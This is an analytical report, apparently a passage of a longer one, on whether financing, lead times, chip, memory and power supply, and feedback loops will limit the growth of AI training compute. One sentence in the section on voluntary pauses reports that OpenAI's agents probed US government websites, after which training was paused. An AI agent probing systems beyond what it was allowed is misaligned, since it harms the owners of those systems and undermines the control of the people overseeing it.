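| Chips, senior (A2) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
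| Chips, junior (B) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Data centers | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at one site, Lake Mariner | Google |

Senior lenders are repaid before junior lenders. Broadcom, which ships Google's TPUs, also promised to cover losses on the senior debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders have neither protection and charge 2.75 percentage points more than the larger group of senior lenders. Broadcom's promise is worth at most that difference to the lenders, because part of the difference compensates the junior lenders for being repaid last. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year.

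Google supports the data center loans in a similar way. At Lake Mariner, Google agreed to step in if Fluidstack defaults, in exchange for rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75 percent interest there, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' computing power. The evidence for this is fairly good for sums of this size. Lenders arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped to $47 billion by May, so they were willing to lend on the expectation of growth. They also lent some money without a supplier's backing.

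But only 13 percent of the chip debt was unprotected. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone have described the deal as the first on a platform meant to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. If every gigawatt needed as much support as the first, Broadcom or other suppliers would have to guarantee about $500 billion. Lenders might accept smaller guarantees once Anthropic has a record of paying on time, as Epoch AI expects. If they don't, the suppliers' own credit could limit how much computing capacity can be financed.

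The case also provides little evidence about what would happen if AI investment tripled each year. The first such increase, from $1 trillion to $3 trillion, would require $2 trillion in new money, 40 times as much as Anthropic's plan. Lenders who offer $50 billion at 5.75 to 8.5 percent may charge far higher rates for $2 trillion, and one set of loans is not enough to determine how steeply rates rise with the amount borrowed.

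### Circular finance and overbuilding

When a supplier guarantees its customer's debt, some of the supplier's sales depend on that guarantee. This is one form of what critics call circular financing. It lowers the cost of credit while business is good but concentrates losses in a downturn. If demand for AI fell short and Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose orders for new chips while owing money on those it had already sold.

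Selling the machines might not cover much of the debt either. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, a two-year-old rack competes with equally powerful new equipment at 55 percent of the old rack's original price. By the end of a five-year lease, the figure is 22 percent. Regular repayments reduce the debt over the same period, and a chip shortage would keep old racks valuable. But if companies had built too much, there would be no shortage, and lenders would have to sell used chips into a market that already had too many.

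The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in 2026 that AI companies increasingly depend on circular financing, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The IMF thought a prolonged war in the Middle East could significantly slow AI investment, and that a pullback could hurt those companies, though the overall effect on financial stability appeared modest. The IMF also considers how the risk of obsolescence could affect profit margins and debt in its April financial stability report, IMF (2026).

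The New Arab reports that Apollo, Blackstone and three other firms have limited how much money investors can take out of their private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Apollo-managed funds and Blackstone are also financing chips for Anthropic. The turbulence in private credit, which the IMF regarded as contained so far, could make credit for AI more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI.

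Credit can extend the trend for some years, but it can also make growth stop more suddenly, because lenders can withdraw within months, while a chip shortage eases gradually as factories open. If companies overbuilt, the data centers would still exist, so the world would have more computing power for a while than it otherwise would, and developers with cash could rent it cheaply, but investment in further capacity would fall most.

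### Longer lead times

Even investors with enough money may want to see results before they spend more. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought as much as $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would rather increase spending about tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next increase. Each round would take longer than the last, because larger investments depend on slower steps in the supply chain.

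| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

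The newsletter's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The five-year delay is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would postpone the date by less than two years. The newsletter's delay is longer because it has the delays accumulate as investment grows. In one place, it also uses 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and it describes 4 months as plausible.

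Spending has not slowed since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. This is weak evidence against the argument, because both companies have mostly rented capacity that other firms had already planned, and they can take a larger share of existing chips without waiting for factories. The delays should matter more once their share stops growing.

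Anthropic's financing more directly challenges the argument's assumption that investors wait for returns before committing more. Its lenders paid for buildings before construction began and before they knew how much the company would earn. Anthropic also saved time by using five sites at once, because each developer already had land, permits or a grid connection. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years would have been typical. But a new chip factory still takes four to five years.

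### Forecasts of a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, said in February 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", and gave his reasons in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, or practice on scored tasks. Ord thought developers could increase the compute for this training about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again.

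If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.1 to 2 units, or by about 80 percent. A second tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units, or more than fivefold. Reinforcement learning could therefore grow very fast while it was a small part of the compute budget, much as OpenAI could while it had a small part of the world's chips. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

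Ord also pointed out that the method works mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and that the cost of having models work longer on each question rises steeply. His forecast is about how much computing power will contribute to progress, not how much suppliers can deliver. He said computing power would be perhaps half as important as in the past, though a new method could change this.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replied that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute (actual compute adjusted for better algorithms) still grows tenfold every 1.6 years. Most of that growth comes from algorithms, so the argument depends on whether researchers could keep improving them at the same rate without increasingly large experiments. Epoch AI expected algorithmic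 improvements to become harder to find if computing power grew more slowly.

*Slowdown After 2028* arrives at a similar date by looking at investment. It predicts that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, the present pace cannot last beyond about 2029, and training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly. If this means that the exponent shrinks by that factor, growth would fall from 4.2-fold a year to between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold, about what better chips and a slowly rising budget would provide. Matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

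These forecasts and You's calculation put the slowdown between 2027 and about 2031. Most of them start from the same growth rates and assume that spending cannot keep multiplying, so they are not independent. None rules out further growth at the pace that chips improve and revenue rises. All of them would be too pessimistic if AI soon earned enough to fund the next increase in spending. Some economic models allow for this by letting investors choose how much to spend.

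### Pauses by choice

Developers can also stop training even when they have the chips and the money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

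These pauses were fixed limits in the sense that spending more on chips or electricity would not have ended them. But they could end as soon as the developer, or a government that had ordered a pause, changed its mind. Money could help only indirectly, by paying for work on the safeguards.

A pause's effect on the trend depends on its length. If compute grows fourfold a year and a pause delays everything by two weeks, the largest run at any later date is about 5 percent smaller. A six-month delay halves it. In practice, new chips keep arriving during a pause, so a developer may be able to catch up afterwards with a larger run. The developer also has to keep paying for idle chips, and a long pause could be very expensive for one with five-year leases.

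## Economic models in which investment responds

Forecasters who extend a spending trend have to decide when it will end, and they can't tell that from the trend alone. Economic modelers try to work it out from the reasons companies invest. Early models still fixed the path of spending in advance, while later ones let spending rise as AI becomes more useful.

### An assumed path of spending

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute this would take from comparisons with biology, such as the computing a human brain does over a lifetime, and called these estimates biological anchors. She then projected how much compute a developer could buy:

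C(t) = W(t) × F(t)

Here W is the most that any developer will spend on one training run and F is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra put W at $1 billion in 2025 and assumed it would double every two years until it approached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this cap on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. One percent of American GDP in 2020 was about $210 billion, so spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s and then grow only as fast as the economy.

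For 2025, Cotra's figures of $1 billion for a training run and 4e17 operations per dollar multiply to 4e26 FLOP. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, partly because two errors offset each other. At the 2024 rental prices that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, training Grok 4 would cost about $500 million, half of what Cotra expected, but each dollar would buy more than twice as many operations as she expected. In 2022 she had already lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025.

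Other forecasters did worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with the predictions of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who took part in a tournament on existential risks. Their answers on willingness to spend differed substantially from hers, and implied that the most expensive training run would cost only about $35 million by the middle of the decade.

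Spending has been growing much faster than Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, it doubles every nine and a half months, and a developer starting from $500 million would reach $210 billion in about seven years, around 2032. No developer is near Cotra's cap yet, because the cap applies to a single training run, while the capital expenditure approaching 1 percent of world output is that of the whole industry.

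Her path also does not depend on what AI earns. W in 2028 is the same whether the models of 2027 are useless or do half the world's programming.

### Spending that rises with automation

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which spending does respond. AI trained with more compute can do a larger share of the tasks that people do, which raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Once AI has automated enough work for investors to notice, they spend a larger share of output on computing, which leads to more automation.

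The speed of the process depends on what Davidson called the FLOP gap, which is how many times more compute it takes to automate every task than to begin to greatly affect the economy. If the gap is 10,000 and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms, developers cross the gap in 3.7 years. If early automation led investors to spend enough to raise the growth in effective compute to 36-fold a year, developers would cross it in 2.6 years.

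Davidson still assumed the size of the response, choosing how fast spending would grow before and after investors took notice. The next step was to work out how much investors ought to spend.

### An investor who chooses

In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investment is chosen by what economists call a social planner, an imaginary decision maker who controls the whole economy and wants people to consume as much as possible over time. The model's three parts turn money into computing power, computing power into automated work, and work into output, some of which the planner reinvests.

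In the first part, the world has a stock of computing hardware Q, measured in operations per year. It changes according to

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

where I is investment in new hardware, H is the computing power a dollar buys and δ is the share of the stock lost each year, about 30 percent. Effective compute is Q × S, where S measures the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms make every installed chip more useful, while better hardware only helps new purchases.

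The planner can raise H and S by paying for research. For algorithms, the growth rate is

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is research spending and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is positive, improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Steady progress then requires ever more spending. If R grows at a constant rate, S eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. An equation of the same form governs hardware. Epoch AI also added ceilings, so that progress slows as either technology approaches the best that is physically possible.

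The second part of the model assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute. If full automation takes 1e36 effective FLOP and the FLOP gap is a factor of a million, little is automated below 1e30 FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that automates another sixth of the work left at that point. With a gap of 1,000, automation starts only at 1e33 FLOP, but each tenfold increase then automates a third. Up to a point, a developer can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computing per task when running the AI. Depending on the task, 10 to 100 times as much can replace a training run ten times as large.

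In the third part, tasks are complements: more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automation. Suppose AI could do half of all tasks in unlimited quantities. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one replaces another, is 0.5, the economy's effective supply of labor would rise at most fourfold. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks, it would rise 100-fold. These figures assume that displaced workers move to the tasks AI can't do. If they can't move, the gains would be twofold and tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.2 and workers who can move, the gains would be 2.4-fold and 18-fold.

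The largest returns therefore come near the end of the process, and the planner has to decide how much consumption to give up for them. In standard growth models of this kind, an investment is worthwhile if its annual return exceeds

β + ηg

where β is the planner's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η measures how strongly the planner prefers steady consumption to a sacrifice now and plenty later. If consumption grows by 20 percent a year and β is 2 percent, investments must return 22 percent when η is 1 and 42 percent when η is 2. Rapid growth thus restrains investment to some extent, because people who will soon be rich have less reason to save.

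### Adjustment costs

Epoch AI's model includes adjustment costs, which make hardware more expensive when the stock grows faster. These costs represent shortages of factory capacity, specialized equipment and other inputs that take time to expand. Without them, the planner could buy any amount of hardware at today's price and might build most of what it wanted immediately.

Let x be the year's new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock. Epoch AI's equation implies that the planner pays, on average,

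((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times the ordinary price. The constant a, measured in years, sets how soon the extra costs become serious, and χ sets how steeply they rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. The table shows what the equation implies if a is one year and 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete annually. The value of a is only illustrative.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Price multiple, χ = 2 | Price multiple, χ = 3 | Price multiple, χ = 4 |
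|---|---|---|---|
| None, only replacement | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Twofold | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Threefold | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Tenfold | 2.3 | 5.9 | 16 |
| Hundredfold | 3.5 | 14 | 62 |

These costs amount to a supply curve for new hardware. With χ at 3, the elasticity of supply is about 1 when the hardware stock doubles every year, about 0.7 when it grows tenfold every year, and never below 0.5. The planner can always get more hardware by paying more, but at high growth rates most of the extra money goes to higher prices.

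Expanding more slowly also makes it cheaper. Adjustment costs depend on growth relative to the existing stock, so once the stock has doubled, suppliers can add twice as much each year at the same price. With χ at 3, a planner that wants ten times the hardware within a year pays 5.9 times the ordinary price. One that doubles the stock every year reaches the same level in 3.3 years and pays 2.3 times the ordinary price. So higher adjustment costs mainly slow the build-up and don't limit its eventual size.

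The only fixed limit on the amount of hardware comes from heat. Epoch AI assumed that the world could not usefully run more than about 2e38 operations a year. It derived this figure from the best possible efficiency of present chip technology and 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The limit is roughly 400 million times the 5e29 or so operations that 15 million H100s would perform in a year of constant use.

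### What the planner decides

In early runs, the planner invested far more than anyone does in practice. Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level then. In a later discussion, Epoch AI put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, reports that world GDP grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the default scenario, compared with the usual rate of about 3 percent a year.

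These results describe what the planner should do, given its goals and knowledge. Actual investment in 2025 was a small fraction of $25 trillion, so there is little reason to expect the growth that such spending would have produced. Epoch AI took the gap as a sign that the world might be underinvesting in AI. That could be true, because a company keeps only part of the benefit of its research, so it invests less than would be best for everyone.

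But the planner in the basic model also knows exactly how much compute each task will take to automate, and no real investor does. Companies may invest less than the planner simply because they are less certain of the outcome.

*GATE* has optional settings for both explanations. One reduces the benefit that the planner expects from each dollar of research. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue. The planner considers several possible relationships between compute and automation, which start out identical, but some level off before AI can do every task. As training runs grow, the planner can rule some of them out. Under this second setting, the planner invests later and less.

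The model also leaves out data shortages, competition between companies and any separate limit on electricity, all of which could slow investment. But it may understate the benefits of full automation, because AI in the model raises output only by doing existing work and not by speeding up research outside computing.

### A boom of fixed length

*The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, takes investment as given and examines whether the United States could accommodate it. Its scenarios extend recent investment trends and differ in how long the boom lasts. The longest, modeled on the Second Industrial Revolution, continues for eight years or more. One based on the spread of personal computers ends in 2028, after five years, and one based on the dot-com boom ends after two.

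CSIS calculated how many chips each spending path would buy and how much power they would need. It assumed that the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by 48 percent a year, an estimate that includes better algorithms as well as cheaper chips. In the most aggressive scenario, capital spending totals $2.35 trillion by 2030. The table compares that scenario's demands with what the economy might supply.

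| Demand | 2024 | 2030 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and depreciation, per year | $30 billion | $430 billion | $7.3 trillion for all other American business in 2030 |
| New H100-equivalents, per year | 2.9 million | 159 million | 300 to 900 million if TSMC made only AI chips |
| Power | 4 GW | 84 GW | 745 GW, American peak demand in 2024 |

CSIS considered power the most serious obstacle, because grid connections, transformers and gas turbines all involved long waits. It judged finance and chips to be manageable.

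The case for finance is weaker than a CSIS estimate suggests. CSIS calculated that generative AI could cover its $430 billion by making American software engineers 42 percent more productive, since their wages should exceed $1 trillion in 2030. But that gain would let companies produce the same software with 30 percent fewer engineers, which saves only about $300 billion. The rest has to come from additional software that customers are willing to pay for.

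These scenarios do not include any response to a shortage. If utilities cannot supply 84 GW, the calculation shows a shortfall, but not whether developers would build their own power stations, pay other users to give up power or buy fewer chips. The calculation is better for identifying which input will run short first than for predicting how much computing power developers will have.

Investment kept rising after the exercise's two-year boom was due to end. AI capital expenditure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and at that rate companies worldwide would spend the aggressive scenario's $2.35 trillion in under two and a half years.

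### Research labor in place of computing

Developers short of chips might instead get more out of the ones they have by finding better algorithms. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a developer could have the equivalent of millions of researchers without any more chips. How much this would help depends on how much research labor can replace the computing power used in experiments.

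The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to labor rises when labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have too little computing to test their ideas. A common formula for research effort is

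F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research computing, L is labor and γ is the weight on computing. The table shows what happens when labor rises 100-fold and computing stays the same, with equal weights and equal starting amounts.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could do no more than double the effort.

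Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of computing and staff, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies greatly increased the computing they used per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes computing and labor strong substitutes.

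The second estimate counts experiments instead of operations. As the largest models grow, an experiment that shows whether an idea works at full scale takes more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computing by the computing used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest model. Each operation had become cheaper, but each experiment needed so many more of them that its cost rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. This estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

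There is some reason to prefer the second specification. If operations were the right thing to count, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the data for the second estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

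The two estimates imply very different limits on computing. If research labor and computing power are substitutes, AI researchers could keep raising effective compute for some time even if chip production stalled, as long as new ideas did not become too hard to find. If they are complements, progress would slow soon after chip supplies did. Whitfill and Wu show that in that case, runaway improvement would require each advance in algorithms to make further advances more than proportionally easier. They consider this implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced runaway progress without AI.

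More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better technology that lets AI do more research with the same chips and better technology that lets it take over tasks only people could do before. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so it does not show when a shortage of computing power for either would stop an acceleration.

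### Feedback loops

A shortage of chips matters less if AI soon earns enough to pay for many more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a general account of how AI progress could reinforce itself. In this account, more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable, and also raises output or revenue, which pays for more computing power and data.

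Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to the one before it. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the loops together are strong enough, AI progress speeds up without any outside increase in researchers or computing. The nine economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They calibrated only the loop through algorithms, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In past data, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 15 points to the index. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms should raise the index as much as doubling compute, so a one-point gain corresponds to algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient.

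The economists also assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The economists spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and concluded that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

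The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The table shows how the threshold changes with this rate if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain needed per index point |
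|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At tenfold improvement, the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey would exceed the threshold. But technical workers in another survey reported that AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling over 16 points comes to 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold at any of these rates.

Better algorithms may also need more compute before they help. In the economists' extreme example, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Once A exceeds T, further improvements in algorithms do nothing until the developer has more compute. Algorithms have advanced faster for large models than for small ones, which is some evidence of this pattern. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because compute was growing, and might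 find other methods if that growth stopped.

No one has yet estimated the strength of the feedback loop through investment. For the loop to sustain itself through training compute alone, each index point would have to raise the money available for computing by about 15 percent. If revenue tripled while the index rose by 16 points, the gain would be 7 percent per point, about half the required amount. The 15 percent threshold applies if twice the money buys twice the computing. With a supply elasticity of 1, twice the money buys only about 1.4 times as much, and the threshold rises to roughly 31 percent. Investment therefore seems unlikely to sustain an acceleration by itself while chip supply is tight, though it could add to the effect of better algorithms.

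### Parameters that nobody has measured

The main objection to all these models is that their results depend on numbers nobody has measured. *GATE* acknowledges that the compute needed for automation, the adjustment costs and the gap between private and social returns to research are all highly uncertain. Two of the economists behind the calibration work at the AI evaluation organization METR. In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

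Modelers reply that a forecast still makes assumptions when it leaves out the numbers. Cotra's spending path, for example, implies that investors will not react to what AI can do, but the report never had to defend this as an estimate. With a formal model, critics can change an assumption and see how the results change. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called it "a rich analytical framework" for this kind of work.

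Epoch AI responded to critics who think the model omits important bottlenecks. It agreed that no single model could include them all, but warned that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable may be forcing the model to produce the answer they wanted. That warning is fair, but leaving bottlenecks out can bias the results in the same way. If a model implies that the world should invest more than a fifth of its output in a technology within the year, the model's assumptions deserve at least as much suspicion as investors' judgment.

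Some of the missing numbers could be measured. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either one alone would help very little, the two are probably complements. The economists also ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

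Adjustment costs may be easier to measure from outside, because they should appear in the prices of chips, memory and electricity when buyers try to expand quickly. *GATE* cannot yet use this evidence, because its planner owns everything and does not trade, so the model has no market prices.

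## Market evidence on chips, memory and electricity

Until recently, the prices of chips, memory and electricity revealed little about adjustment costs, because AI chips used only a small share of the output of most factories and power plants. In 2025 and 2026, the prices of memory and rented chips rose, chip factories filled up, and some data center developers faced years-long waits for electricity. These markets show how much supply has responded to spending so far.

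### From lithography machines to packaged chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make logic wafers, cuts the wafers into the dies that do an AI chip's arithmetic, and packages the dies with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that output grows only as fast as the slowest step allows. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before, so even a supply chain with spare capacity needs about four months to respond to an order.

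Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. They could therefore get little more packaging or memory by outbidding other buyers, and Epoch AI concluded that these two inputs were the main limits on production that year.

TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes packaging as the binding constraint of 2023. By 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis called it "tight but easing". This is the clearest case in the chip industry of a limit that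 rose within a couple of years of buyers reaching it. Some shortages remained. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging.

In early 2025, TSMC was using about 70 percent of its capacity to make 3-nanometer logic chips, which include the newest AI chips. By the end of the year it was using all of it, and at times exceeded the planned maximum by delaying maintenance. After that, TSMC could add little output without new factories, which take two to four years to build and sometimes longer. Customers have reserved all of TSMC's capacity for the next generation of chips through 2028, and all the output of an Arizona factory on which construction had not begun.

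Wafers ran short even though AI used only 12 percent of them. One reason is that the newest AI chips compete for the 3-nanometer lines, while Epoch AI's figure covers several generations of manufacturing, from 3 to 5 nanometers. According to CNAS, TSMC also sets capacity aside for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. A 12 percent share also doesn't leave room for many more years of fast growth. If AI's use of these wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, AI would need 48 percent of them in 2027 and 96 percent in 2028.

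### Why suppliers did not build earlier

TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then. During the pandemic chip shortage, customers had placed duplicate orders to make sure of getting enough. Manufacturers had expanded to meet these orders and were left with factories they could not fill.

Memory makers have gone through this many times. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, since each cycle of high prices and overbuilding bankrupted some of the rest. At TSMC, chief executive C. C. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, told Scientific American that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory and could not keep it 80 percent busy. That is surely an exaggeration for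 a single factory, but it explains why a supplier might reject an order that its customer is quite willing to pay for. The interview appeared as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

Suppliers are investing more. In January 2026 TSMC announced capital expenditure of up to $56 billion for the year. Asian chipmakers together reportedly planned to spend $136 billion, 25 percent more than in 2025. If output responded to investment as TSMC's output did between 2014 and 2023, the extra spending would eventually yield about 13 percent more wafers. Most of the growth in computing power must therefore come from better chips and from a larger share of wafers going to AI.

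The wafer shortage of 2026 thus largely results from what suppliers believed in 2023 and 2024. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. His forecast implies that supply takes several years to respond to a boom in demand, about as long as construction times would suggest.

### Memory prices

Prices for some kinds of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. The price of flash memory, which stores data long term, rose by more than 300 percent.

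Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory by stacking DRAM dies, and each gigabyte takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A maker that moves 10 percent of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory therefore loses 10 percent of its original output in gigabytes and gains back only 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Converting factories was the quick way to supply AI in 2024, but it left less memory for everyone else. AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so less capacity remains to convert.

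Some of the adjustment has come from buyers rather than from higher factory output. Analysts expect the memory shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 percent, which frees memory for AI. Meta is using old servers for longer because it can't get new ones fast enough.

CNAS gives no figure for how much output rose in response to these prices. If memory makers had raised DRAM output by 20 percent while the price rose sevenfold, the implied elasticity of supply would be about 0.09. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the sevenfold increase applies only to some products, but almost any plausible output figure would imply that supply was very inelastic within the year.

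Revenue is easier to find than output but less informative, because it can rise through higher output or higher prices. Micron put the market for high-bandwidth memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. If the elasticity of supply is 4, that increase in spending buys 70 percent more memory at a price 14 percent higher. If the elasticity is 0.2, the same increase buys only 12 percent more memory at a price 74 percent higher.

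SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030. He knows his industry's building plans better than outsiders do, but memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Past booms ended when new factories opened together, which gives some reason to doubt his forecast, though it could prove right if demand keeps growing faster than the capacity companies are building now. Buyers can do little about supply in the next year or two, because makers have committed much of their output under long-term contracts, and CNAS notes that additional capacity is unavailable at any price once this happens.

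### What it costs to rent a chip

Rental prices react faster than anything else in the supply chain, because the number of chips in operation changes little from week to week. They normally fall as better chips arrive. Computing power per dollar usually improves 1.35-fold a year, so a three-year-old chip should rent for 41 percent of its original rate.

Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to analyses from SemiAnalysis and the rental-price tracker Silicon Data, both cited by CNAS. Silicon Data's index for the newer B200 rose about 15 percent, from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5.04 in mid-March. Demand must have grown much faster than buyers and sellers had expected. For the H100, the comparison with the normal decline in price matters more than the rise itself, because a three-year-old chip that merely kept its price would cost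 about two and a half times what the trend implies.

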